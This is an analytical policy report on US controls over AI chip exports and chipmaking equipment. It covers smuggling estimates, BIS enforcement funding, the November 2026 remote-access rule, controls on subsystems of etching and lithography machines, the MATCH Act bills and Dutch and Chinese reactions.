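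Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The Super Micro charges have yet to be proved, and the Megaspeed figure rests on press reports of missing chips. If both are badly overstated, the estimate built on the list would fall substantially. Still, it is now hard to argue that smuggling is negligible, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stopped making that argument in his Senate testimony on 3 December 2026.

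### Money and officers

The plan's call for more monitoring matched a request that Commerce had already made. In June 2025, a month before the plan, the administration was asking Congress for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026. The money would have paid for nearly 200 more enforcement agents in the United States and raised the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

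Congress gave BIS a $44 million increase for enforcing controls and protecting sensitive technology, and BIS then began hiring, particularly agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* gives the resulting budget as $235 million. By those figures, BIS got about two-fifths of the increase it wanted. It is unclear how many of the new officers have taken up posts abroad.

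The administration asked for another $215 million for fiscal 2027, which would nearly double the budget. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 40 more officers abroad, 38 engineers and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. Kessler defended the request before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 (Torres 2026, *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era*). The fiscal year began on 1 October, but Congress does not appear to have granted the money by early December.

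| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million, with nearly 200 more agents and 18 more officers abroad | $235 million, including a $44 million increase |
| 2027 | $450 million, with 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad | No known grant by early December 2026 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible for enforcement as a whole, since the penalty on Applied Materials two months earlier was larger than BIS's entire annual budget. But such fines come from established companies that keep records and can pay. The agents who pursue chip smugglers may bring in the least money, because a shell company can disappear without paying.

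The shortage of staff is the better argument for the money. ARI's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) pointed out that smugglers often work through places with limited enforcement capacity, and asked for more officers on the ground and better computer systems. Forty more officers would bring the number abroad to at least four times the 2025 total. It is hard to judge whether 40 is the right number because GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one year at a time.

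No agency appears to have announced the new effort with intelligence officials. The closest public sign of it is the request for 57 people to work on leads and prosecutions, but they would be BIS's own staff. The publicly visible steps are a modest increase in funding for inspections and a much larger request that Congress has not yet acted on.

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from BIS, made the biggest change to the chip controls since the plan. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

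Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. The main gain for end-use monitoring is that BIS will now receive applications naming buyers in these five countries and can check those buyers before the chips arrive.

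The rule also deals with renting computing power, which critics had called a gap in the plan. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The new rule controls the chips going into the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies worldwide, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can get its chips without a country licence but still needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer.

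"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. At about $25,000 per chip, a price implied by Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, a small cluster of 750 H100s would cost about $19 million.

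The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources and work as a whole. A Chinese company might stay under the limit by renting 500 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Those sites could be enough to run finished models for customers, but training one large model across them would require connecting them. The rule also covers indirect access through a cloud reseller. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but not systems that generate text, images, video or code.

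Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so disputes could arise over deals that companies made believing the rules allowed them.

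Finally, the rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced, including its three tiers of countries and its controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips, so chips made abroad remain covered.

### Whether the plan led to the rule

The best evidence connecting the November rule to the AI Action Plan is BIS's regulatory plan for 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier, it indicated that BIS would carry out the Action Plan's export-control parts together with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026. The November rule, issued about seven weeks late, contains the repeal. It also fits the Action Plan's aim of covering the countries through which smugglers divert chips.

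But much of the rule has other origins. BIS had announced the repeal two months before the plan was published. Bloomberg reported on 4 July 2025, almost three weeks before the plan, that Commerce had drafted restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. The plan contains nothing on remote access, the subject of the rule's title. The rule's summary and the opening of its background section do not mention the plan. They cite Executive Order 14434 to explain why BIS now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

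The plan gave Commerce alone the lead on monitoring diversion, but BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations.

Reporters linked the rule's timing to Nvidia's troubles. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that Huang had stepped down days earlier, after reports about his personal conduct that included his relationship with a businesswoman connected to Megaspeed. He returned to the job on 23 November. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. The affair may explain why the rule came out that week, but it probably doesn't explain the rule's contents,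 because the Journal also called the rule "long-awaited" and officials are unlikely to have written 132 pages in a few days.

The plan deserves some credit for keeping the subject on BIS's agenda, but given the earlier draft and the promised repeal, BIS might well have issued a similar rule without the plan.

### Country choice, cost and capacity

Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not give evidence for each country on its list or show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old controls. The public evidence is strongest for Malaysia, because of the trade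 gap, and for Singapore, where Megaspeed is based. It is weaker for Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but honest buyers in Brazil cannot tell whether it does. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list.

Complying with the rule will also be expensive. Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and chip sellers must find out whom the data centres serve. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the country licence, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in the five countries. Companies may also have trouble getting advice. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS analysis published ten days before the rule took effect, found that Commerce was emphasising enforcement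 and engaging less with industry.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, also concerns ownership. It extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they own by 50% or more, so that a listed company could not buy through such a subsidiary instead. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China, and moved its effective date to 10 November 2026. Miller & Chevalier noted in the summer of 2026 that the rule would take effect on that date without further action by BIS, so it should be in force now unless BIS extended the suspension. The suspension shows that the administration was willing to give up a measure against diversion, at least for a year, to help a trade deal.

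The most serious objection is BIS's limited capacity. BIS processed licence applications more slowly than usual in 2025 and early 2026, after heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. It now also has to handle applications for five more countries and for data centres anywhere in the world that have large Chinese customers. If its officers are too busy to visit buyers, BIS will have to either delay legitimate sales or approve licences based on paperwork alone.

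## Controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines

The plan's third enforcement recommendation was to control the subsystems of chipmaking machines. China needs these machines to make its own AI chips, and the more chips it can make, the less it needs to smuggle.

### Inside an etching machine

An etcher carves circuit patterns into a silicon wafer. Pumps empty a chamber of air, and flow controllers let in a measured mix of gases. A generator feeds radio-frequency power into the gas and turns it into a plasma, which eats away the exposed parts of the wafer. The power reaches the chamber through a matching network, a circuit that keeps adjusting itself so that the plasma absorbs the power instead of reflecting it. The wafer sits on an electrostatic chuck, a ceramic plate that holds it flat with electric charge and helps control its temperature.

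Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron sell complete etchers, but toolmakers buy many of the subsystems from specialists.

| Subsystem | Some of the makers |
|---|---|
| Radio-frequency generator | Advanced Energy and MKS (United States) |
| Matching network | Comet (Switzerland), Advanced Energy, MKS |
| Electrostatic chuck | Shinko Electric and NGK (Japan) |
| Vacuum pump | Edwards (Britain), Ebara (Japan) |
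| Vacuum valve | VAT (Switzerland) |
| Gas flow controller | Horiba (Japan), MKS |

A Chinese toolmaker that can buy these parts still has to design the chamber and work out how to etch each material, but it doesn't have to spend years learning to build a stable generator first.

A factory with an imported etcher needs these parts as replacements, because chucks wear out and pumps fail. If the etcher's manufacturer can no longer send spares, the factory may be able to buy them from the companies that made the original parts.

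Lithography machines, which print the patterns, are harder to assemble this way. The Dutch company ASML gets the light sources for its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, and its lenses from Germany's Zeiss. The main alternative light source comes from Gigaphoton, in Japan, so a Chinese lithography company has few suppliers to choose from.

Many etcher parts also go into machines that make solar panels and displays. Controlling every radio-frequency generator would disrupt a lot of ordinary trade, so BIS would have to find technical limits that separate the parts for advanced chips from the rest.

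### What US rules already covered

BIS can control an item because of what it is, or because of who will use it and for what. In October 2022 it did both, listing certain advanced machines and requiring licences for American goods going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips or to the production of chipmaking equipment in China. It also barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence, which made it hard for American toolmakers to service machines there.

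BIS added more machines to the list in October 2023, including some DUV lithography tools. It also narrowed the rule on Chinese toolmaking to goods that appear on Commerce's control list, which left out many ordinary parts. In December 2024 it blacklisted 140 more companies, including the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech. At the same time, it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and many other countries.

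The plan was right that many subsystems were uncontrolled, though the gap was smaller for American companies than for their foreign competitors. An American company needs a licence to sell Naura any generator, because Naura is on the blacklist. It may not need one to sell an unlisted generator to a Chinese trading company, unless it knows or should know where the generator will end up. A control on the subsystem itself would close that loophole, because the seller would need a licence for any customer in China. But a Japanese chuck or a Swiss matching network mostly falls under Japanese or Swiss law, so the control would cover these parts only if the allies adopted it too or Washington imposed it on them.

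### What the executive branch did

The Wilson Center audit found no major revision of the equipment controls, but that does not rule out an unpublished measure. BIS can impose a licence requirement on an individual company by letter, and it need not publish the letter. It sent such letters to makers of chip-design software in May 2025, then withdrew them within weeks as part of a trade arrangement with Beijing.

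In April 2026, nine months after the plan called on Commerce to develop subsystem controls, House members were drafting a bill that would require the government to study which subsystems to control. This is further evidence that Commerce had not finished developing the controls.

BIS tightened one equipment rule soon after the plan came out. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. It later gave both companies annual approvals for 2026. The change gave BIS more say over those factories but did not address parts for Chinese toolmakers.

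In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had sold machines to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without the required licences. The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials had sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China in 2021 and 2022, after BIS had blacklisted SMIC. The penalty, about twice the value of the sales, will make other companies warier of routing partly built machines through a third country. But BIS was enforcing a restriction from 2020, not the new controls that the plan asked for.

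### What the MATCH Act would cover

The MATCH Act would go much further. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. Both bills have Democratic co-sponsors.

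Each bill would have Commerce and the State Department identify the machines and components that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large volumes at comparable quality. The Senate bill defines large volumes as enough to meet 75% of those countries' demand. Quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese product. If Chinese generators met only 60% of demand, foreign generators would therefore stay under control, however good the Chinese ones were.

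The April bills also name machines that the list must include:

- immersion DUV lithography machines, which print through a film of water to get finer detail
- tools for making vertical connections through chips, which manufacturers use to stack the memory in AI processors
- etchers that work at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt

Subsystems come under control in two ways. If the agencies put a component on the list, selling it anywhere in China requires a licence, except to existing foreign-owned factories. The bills also restrict nearly everything that goes to advanced Chinese chip factories or to Chinese toolmakers, whether or not it is on the list. The second route matters more for a company such as Naura, because it would cover ordinary pumps as well as specialised chucks.

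Baumgartner then offered a substitute text for H.R. 8170 for a committee meeting on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he submitted another version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Original bills, April | House substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
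|---|---|---|---|
| First review of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for restricted sales | Denied | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licences denied | Licence required | Licence required |
| Subsystems named for study | None | Six kinds | The same six |
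| Expiry | Five years (House), none (Senate) | Five years | Five years |

The House substitute is softer than the original in most respects, but it comes closest to what the plan recommended. It would require the agencies to consider electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers, and certain radio-frequency generators and matching networks. To leave one of these off the list, they would have to explain their method and certify that the government had no information indicating that it belonged there, which might be hard to do for a DUV light source.

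The substitute also makes it easier to drop items later. Under the original bills, the agencies would judge China's abilities as they stood on the day the law was enacted. The substitute removes that fixed date, so an annual review could drop a subsystem from the controls once China made a good one. The substitute no longer names the low-temperature etchers, cobalt machines or tools for vertical connections, though some of them may fall under export categories that it still covers.

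The June amendment leaves more to the agencies' judgment. It drops a clause that would have automatically covered subsystems and parts that already face a presumption of denial in the United States or an allied country. The agencies would also compare Chinese products with what the United States and its allies sell, rather than with the global market leader, as earlier versions specified. That could make it easier for a decent Chinese product to count as comparable, and so free its foreign rivals from control. The agencies could also keep their list confidential, although the regulations would be public.

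Faisal reports that the version headed for the defence bill in December gives allies 150 days, as in the original bills, and that negotiators softened the servicing rule from a ban to a licence requirement, as in the House substitute. If Trump signed it in mid-December, the allies would have until mid-May 2027, compared with mid-August under the House's 240 days.

A licence requirement for servicing could still amount to a ban. The substitute's section on annual reports requires the agencies to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which seems to mean a presumption of denial. Machines already in China need regular repairs and software updates, so BIS's handling of these applications may affect Chinese output sooner than the limits on new sales do.

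### Persuading allies, then pressing them

The plan advised the administration to encourage allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", or take over the sales that American companies give up. If allies did backfill, the plan recommended using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which here would be duties on goods from countries whose companies supplied China.

The MATCH Act follows the same order but sets a deadline. The agencies must start negotiating as soon as the act becomes law. At the deadline, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls or give Congress a list of those that do not. Commerce must then apply American controls to exports from the listed countries. It can lift them for a country that later adopts matching controls, but must restore them if that country's controls no longer match.

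The act would greatly extend American jurisdiction over foreign goods. It could cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold for exports to China is 25% of the machine's value. It could also cover any machine containing a chip designed or made with American technology. The act would have officials presume that chips in general meet this condition, so few modern machines would fall outside its scope.

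Commerce could also forbid the use of American components in machines bound for China, instead of claiming authority over a Dutch lithography machine itself. That restriction would be effective against ASML, which depends on light sources from San Diego.

This pressure works best on complex products. A radio-frequency generator contains chips, but a chuck is mostly ceramic and metal. If a Japanese company makes the chuck with Japanese know-how, Commerce may struggle to find an American connection. For simple subsystems, Washington would depend more on the ally's consent or on tariffs, which don't require any American content. The act doesn't provide for tariffs, so the president still decides whether to follow that part of the plan's advice.

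### Lost sales, substitution and retaliation

House members pressed for tighter equipment controls in a February 2026 letter, and the MATCH Act's opening findings set out the main arguments for them. The findings say that Chinese toolmakers are critical to China's efforts to get around export controls, so they should not benefit from American or allied components. They also say that controls should apply equally to American and allied companies, because if a Japanese company makes a sale that an American one gives up, the United States loses revenue and China still gets the machine. The House substitute reflects this concern by stating that nothing in it directs agencies to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

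ASML has the most to lose. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the company expects about 20% in 2026. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. That is roughly a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, so the figure looks like a worst case in which the company loses almost all its Chinese business.

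ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for finished machines, since a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML becomes a guaranteed customer for a local competitor. The argument is weaker for subsystems, because the local competitor needs those too, and controlling them would slow it down until Chinese suppliers learned to make replacements. That would probably take perhaps a few years for a pump and much longer for lithography optics.

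The Dutch government objects to the extraterritorial reach of the US measures as well as their cost. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", arguing that each country sets its own export rules. The government does accept that some controls are necessary, and had already restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

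The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) also describes Prime Minister Rob Jetten seeking support elsewhere in Europe. By 4 December he was planning to appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Tokyo Electron would face the same restrictions, so Japan has a similar reason to worry.

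The threat could work despite the Dutch objections. The Netherlands might well tighten its own rules to avoid having American ones imposed on ASML, which is what the act is designed to achieve. But the threat could also harm later cooperation, and the United States would still need Dutch and Japanese officials to police exports of small parts that American inspectors will never see.

Beijing has so far responded to the act only with statements, such as the July 2026 denunciation that Chow reported, but it has shown that it can do more. In October 2025, soon after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended the requirement for a year in the trade truce that also put the Affiliates Rule on hold. A law would be harder to suspend in a trade deal, because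 the administration would need Congress's approval unless the text allowed it to act alone. The June amendment allows one delay of up to 60 days, and only if an ally is taking concrete steps to adopt matching controls.

The allies' grace period also gives Chinese companies time to stock up. The drafts would require officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Stockpiling will be harder to prevent for subsystems than for whole machines, because a distributor can store a year's supply of generators in a warehouse, while a lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to install it.
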